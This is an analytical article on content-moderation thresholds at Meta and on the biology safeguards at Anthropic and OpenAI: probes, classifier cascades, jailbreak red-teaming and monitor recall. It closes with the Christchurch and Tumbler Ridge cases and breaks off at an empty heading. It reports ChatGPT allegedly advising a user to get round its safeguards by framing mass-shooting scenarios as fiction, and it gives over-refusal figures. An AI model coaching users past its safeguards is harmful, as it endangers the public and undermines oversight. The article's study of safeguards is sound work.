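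## Different confidence thresholds for different harms: Meta since 2025

In January 2025, Meta changed which violations its software searches for and how confident the software has to be before it acts. These two settings, rather than the order of the review queue, determine which posts the software removes before anyone looks at them.

Until 2025, Meta's filters scanned for any violation of its rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then announced in a video that they would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on milder ones only after someone reported them. The priorities include terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, according to Meta (2026). Zuckerberg also promised to require "much higher confidence" before the filters removed anything. He called this a tradeoff, because Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in exchange for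 fewer wrongful removals.

Meta had reason to change its moderation. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in every ten of those removals, excluding large-scale spam, may have been mistakes. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused so many errors.

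### Two controls and what each one does

Suppose a well-calibrated filter for insults scores 1,000 posts at 0.95, 1,000 at 0.8, 1,000 at 0.6 and 100,000 at 0.005. Then 2,850 of these posts break the rules.

| Setting | Correct removals | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at 0.6 or above | 2,350 | 650 | 500 | 78% |
| Remove at 0.8 or above | 1,750 | 250 | 1,100 | 88% |
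| Remove at 0.95 or above | 950 | 50 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Filter off, wait for reports | 0 | 0 | 2,850, until someone reports them | – |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 prevents 200 false alarms and adds 800 misses. That makes sense only if a wrongful removal is more than four times as bad as a missed insult. Some people would accept that ratio for insults, but hardly anyone would for death threats. If the cut-off is set by weighing the harm from each kind of error, the confidence a filter needs should fall as severity rises.

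Meta now concentrates its filters on severe violations, where misses do the most damage, but its higher confidence requirement lets more of those violations through. Zuckerberg didn't exempt severe categories from the higher requirement, and Meta's integrity reports don't give the threshold for any category. Meta can set severity and confidence separately, but outsiders can't tell whether it requires less confidence for a bomb threat than for a scam.

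Meta also audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. Basing that decision on error rates alone is risky because precision tends to be lower for rare harms, so some of the filters for severe harms could be switched off first. Even if seven in ten of the posts a filter flags as death threats are not threats, the filter may still be worth running, at least if it sends those posts to a person for review.

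Waiting for reports works best when a post upsets the people who see it. The target of an insult may well report it, but members of a closed group who all enjoy the same racist jokes probably won't. It therefore matters which categories count as severe. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that this might be the most important of the January changes. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including incitement to violence. The Center based this on its reading of what the new policy allowed, two months after the announcement, and did not measure what Meta went on to do.

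For teenagers, Meta kept more of the old approach and still hides bullying without waiting for a report. Meta can therefore treat the same post differently depending on who might see it, which is reasonable if severity means harm to the reader.

### Fewer mistakes, and fewer removals

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By August, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it put the reduction at more than 75%.

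Social Media Today objected that a company can reduce its mistakes simply by removing less. Meta acknowledges in its guide to *False Positive Volume* that more enforcement produces more mistakes even if precision stays the same. In *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, EMARKETER reported that removals of hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, while action against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million items to 5.1 million. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so part of the drop in hateful conduct removals reflects posts that no longer broke the rules.

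Precision seems to have improved too. The estimate for December 2024 implies that 80% to 90% of removals were correct. Meta's first global figures, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

If the share of removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 9%, mistakes would fall by 40% with no change in the number of removals. To reduce mistakes by 75%, Meta would also have to remove 58% fewer items. This calculation is rough because it mixes American and global figures, so it shows only that both explanations probably matter.

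Misses are harder to count. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating content. Prevalence barely moved in most categories, but violent and graphic content on Facebook appears to be an exception.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
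| Spring 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributes only the first two increases to its effort to make fewer mistakes, and the new labelling may explain much of the jump in summer 2025. But the decline in late 2025, which Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), followed a change to the detection software, so the filter's settings affect how much people see. A policy that prioritizes enforcement against terrorism and child exploitation would probably let through more gore, and Meta might defend the increase on those grounds.

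SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, pointed out that Meta measures prevalence against its own rules, so when it permits an insult that it used to ban, the insult no longer counts in the statistics even though it is still on the platform. In a survey of users after the changes, reported by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 66% said they had witnessed harmful content. That is consistent with Meta's low percentages, because at a prevalence of 0.08%, someone who views 200 items a day would see a violation about once every six days.

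### When a severe category excuses weak evidence

An operator who takes severity seriously can make the opposite mistake and remove almost anything that might belong to a terrible category. For example, Facebook moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time, according to an internal document disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. The Associated Press reported the figure on October 25, 2021, in *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, which MPR News carried.

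The Associated Press attributes the 77% figure to moderators, so it isn't a classifier's error rate. It probably describes posts that had already come under suspicion, because if Facebook had flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, little would have remained in the site's third most common language. But according to another of the documents, relying too heavily on AI filters in the Middle East led to "a lot of false positives", so the software had a similar problem. Facebook also found that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong.

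Setting the cut-off by the relative harm of misses and false alarms can produce this result when the estimated likelihood is wrong. Suppose a filter gives each of 1,000 Arabic news posts about Hamas a 5% chance of praising terrorism, and a miss does 100 units of harm while a false alarm does one. The best cut-off is about 1%, so the filter removes all of the posts. If only one of them really praises terrorism, the removals prevent 100 units of harm and cause 999. Even if the operator was right about the severity, that is no evidence that the filter's likelihood estimates are accurate, and here they were 50 times too high.

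False alarms also tend to do more harm in severe categories, because the penalties are heavier and the posts are often news. Scores of Palestinian journalists had their accounts deleted, and archives of the Syrian civil war disappeared. If a wrongful removal in the example counts as 10 units instead of 1, the cut-off rises to 9% and the news posts stay up despite the filter's mistake.

When a post is only weakly suspected of severe harm, reviewing it is usually better than removing it. In the example, removing a post has an expected loss of 0.95, so a competent review with a loss of 0.1 is worthwhile. But the reviewer has to understand the post. The Associated Press reported that most of Facebook's Arabic moderators were Moroccan and struggled with the language's 30 or so dialects.

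Later evidence points the same way, though none of it measures the overall error rate. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) examined 448 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. More than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*. An independent review for Meta, described by The Intercept (2022), found that the company's classifier for hostile speech in Arabic worked poorly and that the company had no such classifier for Hebrew.

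Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases of suppressed posts and accounts in October and November 2023, all but one involving peaceful support for Palestinians. It had asked the public for examples, so the cases aren't a representative sample. Most were in English, which suggests that poor Arabic software was only part of the problem. Human Rights Watch also blamed Meta's broad ban on praising or supporting "dangerous organizations". Even a perfectly accurate classifier would remove a harmless political opinion if the rule prohibited it.

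### AI takes over the reviews

By early 2025 Meta was using large language models to take some posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. This saves reviewers' time, but a 1% chance of error matters far more for a reported death threat than for a reported insult. Meta hasn't explained whether it requires more confidence before taking a reported threat out of the queue.

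In March 2026 Meta announced a much larger change. Over the next few years, more advanced AI systems would take over work from outside contractors, including repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. People would keep the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. That division is partly based on severity, since losing an account or being reported to the police can do a person lasting harm. It is also partly based on difficulty, because Meta reserves the most complex decisions for people.

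Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports good early results, including on scams and the impersonation of celebrities. Meta says one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But it gave no results for individual languages, and a system can cover a language such as Arabic while processing it badly.

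*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on Financial Times reporting, describes the target more narrowly, as over 90% of reviews for some types of content by the end of the year. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who had wrongly lost their accounts could often appeal only to AI. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise in March that people would make the final decision on those appeals.

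On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published complaints from Meta employees, which *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises. The employees described AI systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said that some of the remaining teams had half their former staff and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Their accounts include no error counts, so they can't establish how common these failures are.

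Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It had given the same two figures in the summer, as reported in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, so they don't show whether the systems had improved since.

Both sides could be right. Meta's reply gave no breakdown by language or severity, and the next table shows how much variation such averages can hide. All its numbers are invented except the two percentages. It assumes that both sides reviewed the same posts, nine-tenths of them in English.

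| | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on English posts | 900 | 670 |
| Mistakes on Arabic posts | 100 | 200 |
| **All mistakes** | **1,000** | **870 (13% fewer)** |
| Insults found | 950 | 1,075 |
| Death threats found | 50 | 25 |
| **All violations found** | **1,000** | **1,100 (10% more)** |

Arabic speakers would encounter twice as many mistakes, and the AI would miss half of the threats that people used to catch. There is no evidence that Meta's systems miss this many threats, but its averages don't rule it out.

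Meta could settle much of this by publishing more detail. *Precision* (2025) describes the company's precision figure as a single global estimate based on samples in several languages. With 400 labelled removals in one language, Meta could estimate precision for that language to within about 3 percentage points. Misses are rarer, so measuring them would require far larger samples, especially for severe harms.

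Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI resembles the one that removes posts, both may miss many of the same violating posts, as similar guard models do. Reported prevalence would then stay low because it would leave out those posts.

The Oversight Board is now studying these systems. It had welcomed Meta's plan in March for its potential to reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages with little training data, but warned about bias, sarcasm, coded language and crises. On October 1, it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked for public comments on how to route content and escalate it to people, how language models perform in languages with little data, and how outsiders should audit them. Its early access to Meta's new system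 is confidential, so the public may still not learn how errors are distributed across languages or between mild and severe harms.

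## Biology safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI: escalating by subject and suspicion

Meta's filters have to cover everything from insults to terrorism. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a separate, much narrower cascade to stop their chatbots from helping anyone make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Anthropic's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's began with biology. Any real request for help making these weapons is extremely severe, so neither cascade needs to estimate severity message by message.

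### How Anthropic's cascade works

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, on examples it generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

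Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in four steps:

1. While Claude writes an answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of Claude's activations, the internal numbers from which the model produces each word. The result is a logit for "harmful".
2. If that score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model.
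3. The classifier judges the answer together with the prompt.
4. The system combines the two logits and refuses if the result is too high.

The formula for the last step is

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

Suppose the probe gives a student's question a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm. If the classifier's logit is −6, the final score is −1.6, or 17%. If the classifier's logit is 1, the final score is 1.55, or 82%.

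The probe needs very little computing because it reuses activations that Claude has already produced. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would take about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger an escalation.

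The classifier needs to see the prompt because an answer can be ambiguous without it. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" is harmless after a question about bread dough but perhaps not after one about a toxin.

In SafeRoute, the large model's verdict replaces the small one's, whereas here the two scores are combined, with slightly more than half the weight on the probe's, because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with another language-model classifier's. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone.

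### What the tests found

Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals in a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of what it received, so the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

To test robustness, they paid people to try to get the system to answer eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the new system with three earlier designs.

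| Design | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The new system costs about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier and adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

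The evidence that the new system is also more robust is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, and none of them got detailed answers to all eight questions. But even if the new system were no more robust than the oldest design, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or no such vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, where the expected average is 3.7. Skilled attackers outside the paid programme did find jailbreaks that worked across the questions against the cascade of two language models, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

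Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the newer version of the old design in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from other improvements. The probe-based system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, a small drawback given its eightfold saving over the previous cascade.

### How OpenAI's monitor works

Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's first stage checks the conversation's topic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that identifies content about biology and a reasoning model that then assigns that content to one of three classes. Two of the classes concern dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could serve either research or an attack.

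| Class | What it covers | GPT-5's intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Help that would meaningfully advance work on designing, changing, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, including work on vaccines | Give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Answer |

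OpenAI first used these classes for ChatGPT Agent. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares them to red, yellow and green traffic lights. They depend mainly on what the content would let someone do, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker who ask the same question about growing a virus get the same class. This makes them closer to a severity scale than Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is.

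Identifying a question's subject is also easier than judging whether it is harmful. A question about growing a bacterium may come from a student or a poisoner, but it is about biology in both cases. In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier had 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. The reasoning monitor had 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision on a deliberately difficult test set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if the system sometimes blocked safe ones.

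For GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, OpenAI reports recall for the whole cascade.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

Overall recall is probably higher because the monitor can catch a case at either point. If every biology case had both a harmful prompt and a harmful answer, and the two checks' errors were independent, 1.3% of cases would get past both. The actual figure was 5.2%, which suggests the checks often miss the same cases.

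An outside test gave a much lower figure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote its own set of requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, refused 66.2% of them with its safeguards on, and its successor refused 82.9%. SecureBio may draw the line in a different place from OpenAI, and it noted that the answers the model did give varied in risk. But the gap shows that 94.8% measures performance on OpenAI's test, not the share of all dangerous requests the system stops.

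OpenAI has since added a check triggered by suspicion. In two of the three GPT-5.6 models and in GPT-6 Astra, classifiers monitor the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. For higher-risk uses, if the activations suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check runs, then resumes it if that check finds nothing wrong.

### How this differs from escalating by confidence

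The next table shows how a typical confidence-based cascade and the first stages of these two systems would normally treat four messages.

| Message | Confidence-based cascade | Anthropic's probe | OpenAI's topic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| An undisguised request for help with a biological weapon | Blocks without escalating | Escalates | Escalates |
| A question about growing a bacterium, from a student or a poisoner | Escalates | Escalates if suspicious enough | Escalates |
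| Homework about how cells divide | Allows without escalating | Rarely escalates | Escalates |
| A disputed joke about a nationality | Escalates | Doesn't escalate | Doesn't escalate |

Both companies' systems escalate the undisguised request, which is easy to judge, as readily as the ambiguous question. Neither system uses any computing to examine the joke more closely, even though it is hard to judge.

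Both systems can also use a low first threshold, because most people whose messages are escalated notice nothing or only a short pause. Suppose we give a missed harmful request a weight of 10,000, a wrongful refusal a weight of 1 and an automated second look a weight of 0.01. A guardrail with one stage should refuse when the probability of harm passes about one in 10,000. With a reliable second stage, the first stage should escalate when that probability passes about one in a million. For its earlier cascade, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of recorded attacks, and accepted that about a tenth of all traffic would go to the second stage.

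A confidence threshold that treats both labels alike, such as GuardChain's, would allow a weapons question with a score of 0.1 without another check.

Escalating by subject protects best against a guard that is confidently wrong about harm, because the first stage doesn't judge harm. But it takes more compute, because a reasoning model has to check even harmless requests such as schoolchildren's biology homework. Escalating by suspicion takes less compute, but it depends on the probe giving at least a slightly raised score to anything dangerous.

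### What happens after a flag

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that after a flag, the system blocks the answer and starts an automated review. Human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, join when necessary. OpenAI may then suspend the account and, in the worst cases, notify the police.

OpenAI can also respond more mildly by monitoring an account more closely, blocking more of its requests or inviting the user to apply for special access. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI considers potentially high-risk.

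OpenAI looks at accounts as well as messages because it expects that an attacker would need help repeatedly over weeks or months, so it worries less about a single dangerous answer getting past one layer of protection. If the monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each dangerous request, someone who needed ten answers would have a one in ten million chance of getting them all without a flag. In practice the misses are not independent, because an attack that works once may work again. Both companies therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions.

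Tests of GPT-5 give some support to this approach. Nineteen biology PhDs spent about 380 hours attacking the model and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained information of practical use for making a weapon, and says its monitor would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitor, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was still fixing that jailbreak when it published the results, and argued that anyone developing such an attack on the public service would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned.

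### What the first stage misses

The second stage can only correct the first stage's mistakes in conversations that are passed on to it. If the GPT-5 topic classifier misses dangerous biology conversations as often as ordinary ones, a perfect reasoning monitor behind it would still catch only 96% of the dangerous ones. At Anthropic, the probe alone decides on about 94.5% of traffic. If it confidently gives a weapons question a low score, the question never reaches the Haiku classifier and is missed, however good that classifier is.

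Both companies reduce this risk by checking more than once. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring as the answer grows, so a later sentence can trigger an escalation that the opening did not. On every turn, OpenAI checks the user's messages, the model's use of external tools and the final answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, it also runs two kinds of topic classifier and escalates if either flags the content. Random audits would add little because these attacks are so rare that a sample would almost certainly contain none.

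### Harms outside the scope

Both systems would probably do little about a question on which household medicines are deadly together, because it involves neither a weapon of mass destruction nor a self-replicating agent. A death threat is clearly outside the scope of both. The chatbot's own training and the company's ordinary moderation still apply in these cases.

Extending the monitor to another subject takes separate work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a second version of the two-tier monitor, built for cybersecurity, with its own topic classifier and classes of harm. The design is the same, but on GPT-5.6 the cybersecurity monitor's overall recall was 14 points lower than the biology monitor's.

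The scope also depends on what a model can do. OpenAI requires these safeguards for models it rates "High" in biology, meaning they could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In March 2026 it decided that GPT-5.4 mini was below that level, partly because of a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a laboratory. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

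This is a reasonable way to think about severity. If a model adds nothing to what an attacker could already do, a missed request causes little extra harm, however frightening the subject. But the trial's combined estimate was that AI access made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it can't rule out that the models more than doubled their chances. OpenAI kept the High rating for its later and more capable models.

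### Biologists and false alarms

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average across all queries, and the refusals don't fall evenly. If 1% of Claude's traffic concerned advanced biology and chemistry, and all the refusals fell on those queries, their refusal rate would be 5%. A researcher who asked 40 such questions a day would average two refusals. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although in the final system the second stage can overrule it.

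If one biology conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor that blocks 90% of dangerous conversations and 1% of harmless ones will block about 111 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

The underlying chatbot also refuses some requests before any monitor intervenes. OpenAI measures these refusals with difficult test prompts, and the results have changed a lot between models.

| Model | Harmless biology requests refused | Unsafe answers to severe requests |
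|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.4 on both measures, so better training can reduce misses and false alarms together.

Some tradeoff remains between blocking dangerous requests and allowing harmless ones. In SecureBio's test of the models with their safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the dangerous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the extra refusals are worthwhile only if missing a dangerous request is at least 2,200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Most people would accept that ratio for an epidemic, but not every request on SecureBio's list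 could lead to one, and a wrongful refusal does more than inconvenience someone if it delays work on a vaccine.

#### Trusted access

OpenAI's main remedy is to check who is asking. Its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme gives vetted organisations more detailed help with dual-use work but still blocks the most dangerous kinds of assistance.

The expected-harm rule shows why vetting can work. Suppose a question about growing a virus comes from an attacker once in 100,000 times among the public and once in 10 million times among vetted laboratories. If answering an attacker does 1 million units of harm, the expected harm of answering is 10 units for a member of the public and 0.1 for a laboratory. If a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm, the system should refuse the public and answer the laboratory. The information is equally dangerous in both cases, but vetting lowers the likelihood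 of misuse, which the text of the question can't do. A wrongful refusal probably also does more harm to a laboratory than to a member of the public.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse to help with weapons. OpenAI chose not to run monitors that block answers in real time, and instead checks applicants before giving them access. Applicants need a legitimate research purpose with a public benefit, good safety oversight and strong security, and they must limit access to staff who need it. OpenAI monitors use afterwards and can restrict or withdraw access.

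This moves much of the risk from the classifier to the vetting. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account would have a more helpful model and no automatic block on its answers, so OpenAI would have to detect the misuse afterwards. Teran asked in 2025 how OpenAI would vet researchers and balance their needs against security. The Rosalind criteria cover part of this, but they are written for institutions. A student, an amateur or a scientist without a qualifying employer still has to use the public models and accept their false alarms.

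## Two attacks and the thresholds that preceded them: Christchurch and Tumbler Ridge

Both OpenAI's biology safeguards and its general monitoring for violence can lead to a report to the police. In June 2025 the violence monitoring led OpenAI to ban a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, but the company did not tell the police. Eight months later the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. When a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook's software never flagged his livestream. Facebook's trouble was mainly with detection and OpenAI's with escalation, although each company also had trouble at the other stage.

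### Christchurch: a livestream that the software missed

The attacker broadcast on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. Guy Rosen, then a vice president at Facebook, published a timeline the following week in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. According to Rosen, the video had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand Police. It had about 4,000 views in total, so at least 95% of them came after the broadcast ended.

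Rosen gave two reasons for the miss. A classifier needs thousands of examples to learn from, and attacks like this are rare. They also look like some video games, which many people stream. Rosen argued that reviewers could overlook a real attack if the software also flagged thousands of games.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds. Rosen put the number of live broadcasts at millions a day. Suppose there were 2 million, and a more sensitive detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand. Reviewers would have 2,000 extra videos to check each day, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers, so it could have handled this extra work for a harm so severe. But a reviewer who has just cleared hundreds of video game streams may clear the real attack too, and a detector trained on very few examples may not flag it at all.

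Rosen didn't publish the score that Facebook's software gave the video, so it is unclear whether a slightly lower threshold would have caught it.

### Why the first report got no priority

Facebook gave faster review to any report made during a live broadcast, because emergency services may still be able to help someone while the broadcast is going on. In 2018 it extended this to videos that had ended within the past few hours, but only if the user reported them for suicide.

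The first report of the Christchurch video came 12 minutes after the live broadcast ended, and the user had chosen a reason other than suicide. Facebook therefore handled it under different procedures, as it did several later reports.

The rule effectively used the report category as a measure of severity and urgency. This is a reasonable shortcut for suicide, where minutes can matter even after a stream has ended. But the category only records which reason a user picked, so a report of a mass killing could wait behind a report that one person was in danger. Meta's later ranking weighs severity for many kinds of violation, which makes such a delay less likely.

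Rosen did not say when Facebook removed the video, so it is unclear how much damage the slower procedure did. Faster review would have prevented some of the 4,000 views, but it might not have stopped the copying, because someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, an online forum, before anyone alerted Facebook. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they were posted, so roughly a fifth of the copies it found had got past the upload filter. Users had made more than 800 visually distinct versions, some by filming a screen with a phone. Facebook began matching the audio as well as the images.

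### What Facebook changed after Christchurch

Rosen announced that Facebook was re-examining its reporting rules so that more categories would get fast review. This addressed the mistake in triage. He rejected a broadcast delay like the one some television stations use because, with millions of streams a day, it would mostly slow users' reports and the arrival of help.

In May 2019, Good Morning America reported a "one strike" rule under which anyone who broke Facebook's most serious rules even once would lose access to Live for a set period, such as 30 days. The rule does not restrict someone whose first detected offence is the attack itself. Facebook also pledged $7.5 million for research into detecting altered copies, according to TechCentral.

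Facebook also lowered its threshold for removing this one video. It banned every copy, including clips in news reports and posts that condemned the attack. It usually leaves such posts up because they inform people, but here it judged that further spread would do more harm than the loss of some legitimate reporting.

### Tumbler Ridge: an account that OpenAI had already banned

The attack in Tumbler Ridge took place on February 10, 2026. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company had handled the attacker's account before the attack (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify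 credible and imminent planning".

The automated system therefore worked, and so did the first escalation, to a human reviewer at OpenAI. But OpenAI did not escalate the case to the police.

ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. In a lawsuit covered in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026), the government of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused. No court has tested that allegation. If it is true, the people who had looked most closely at the account thought either that it met the standard or that the standard was wrong.

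OpenAI also had a later detection failure. The attacker opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not catch it. OpenAI found the account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban may have left the company knowing less about the attacker, because it separated the user's later conversations from the ones that had worried reviewers.

ChatGPT's own safeguards may have failed too. Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had advised the attacker to get around them by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

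### What the threshold required

OpenAI has worded its old standard in different ways. It told 1130 NewsRadio, a Canadian station, that the standard was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted a "credible or imminent plan". A person can pose a risk without having a plan, and "or" includes cases that "and" excludes. O'Leary's letter is the most formal of the three statements and has the strictest wording.

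In all three versions, severity only determines whether a case involves serious physical harm. Once it does, the same requirements apply whether the possible victim is one person in a fight or everyone in a school. The escalation rule would instead require a lower probability as the potential harm rises. Suppose an unjustified referral does 1 unit of harm, a serious assault does 100 and a school shooting does 10,000, and that police could always prevent the attack after a referral. A referral would then be worthwhile if the probability of an assault exceeded about 1%, or if the probability of a shooting exceeded about 0.01%.

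The word "imminent" causes a different problem. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send officers to someone's home tonight. When the danger is less immediate, the police have more time to make inquiries, which justifies a slower referral, but not a failure to refer.

Imminence is some evidence of likelihood. Someone who has chosen a date and obtained a weapon is more likely to attack than someone who only writes violent scenes. But people don't tell a chatbot everything, so the lack of a date in a conversation is weak evidence that there is no date. The police can look for previous incidents, check for registered weapons and talk to relatives. OpenAI could do none of this, so its reviewers often had no way to tell whether a case met the imminence test they were applying.

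Banning an account on weaker evidence than a police referral requires is reasonable in itself, because losing a ChatGPT account usually harms a person much less than a visit from the police. But a ban only limits what someone can do with ChatGPT, and doesn't reduce the danger they pose without it.

### How many innocent people a lower threshold would affect

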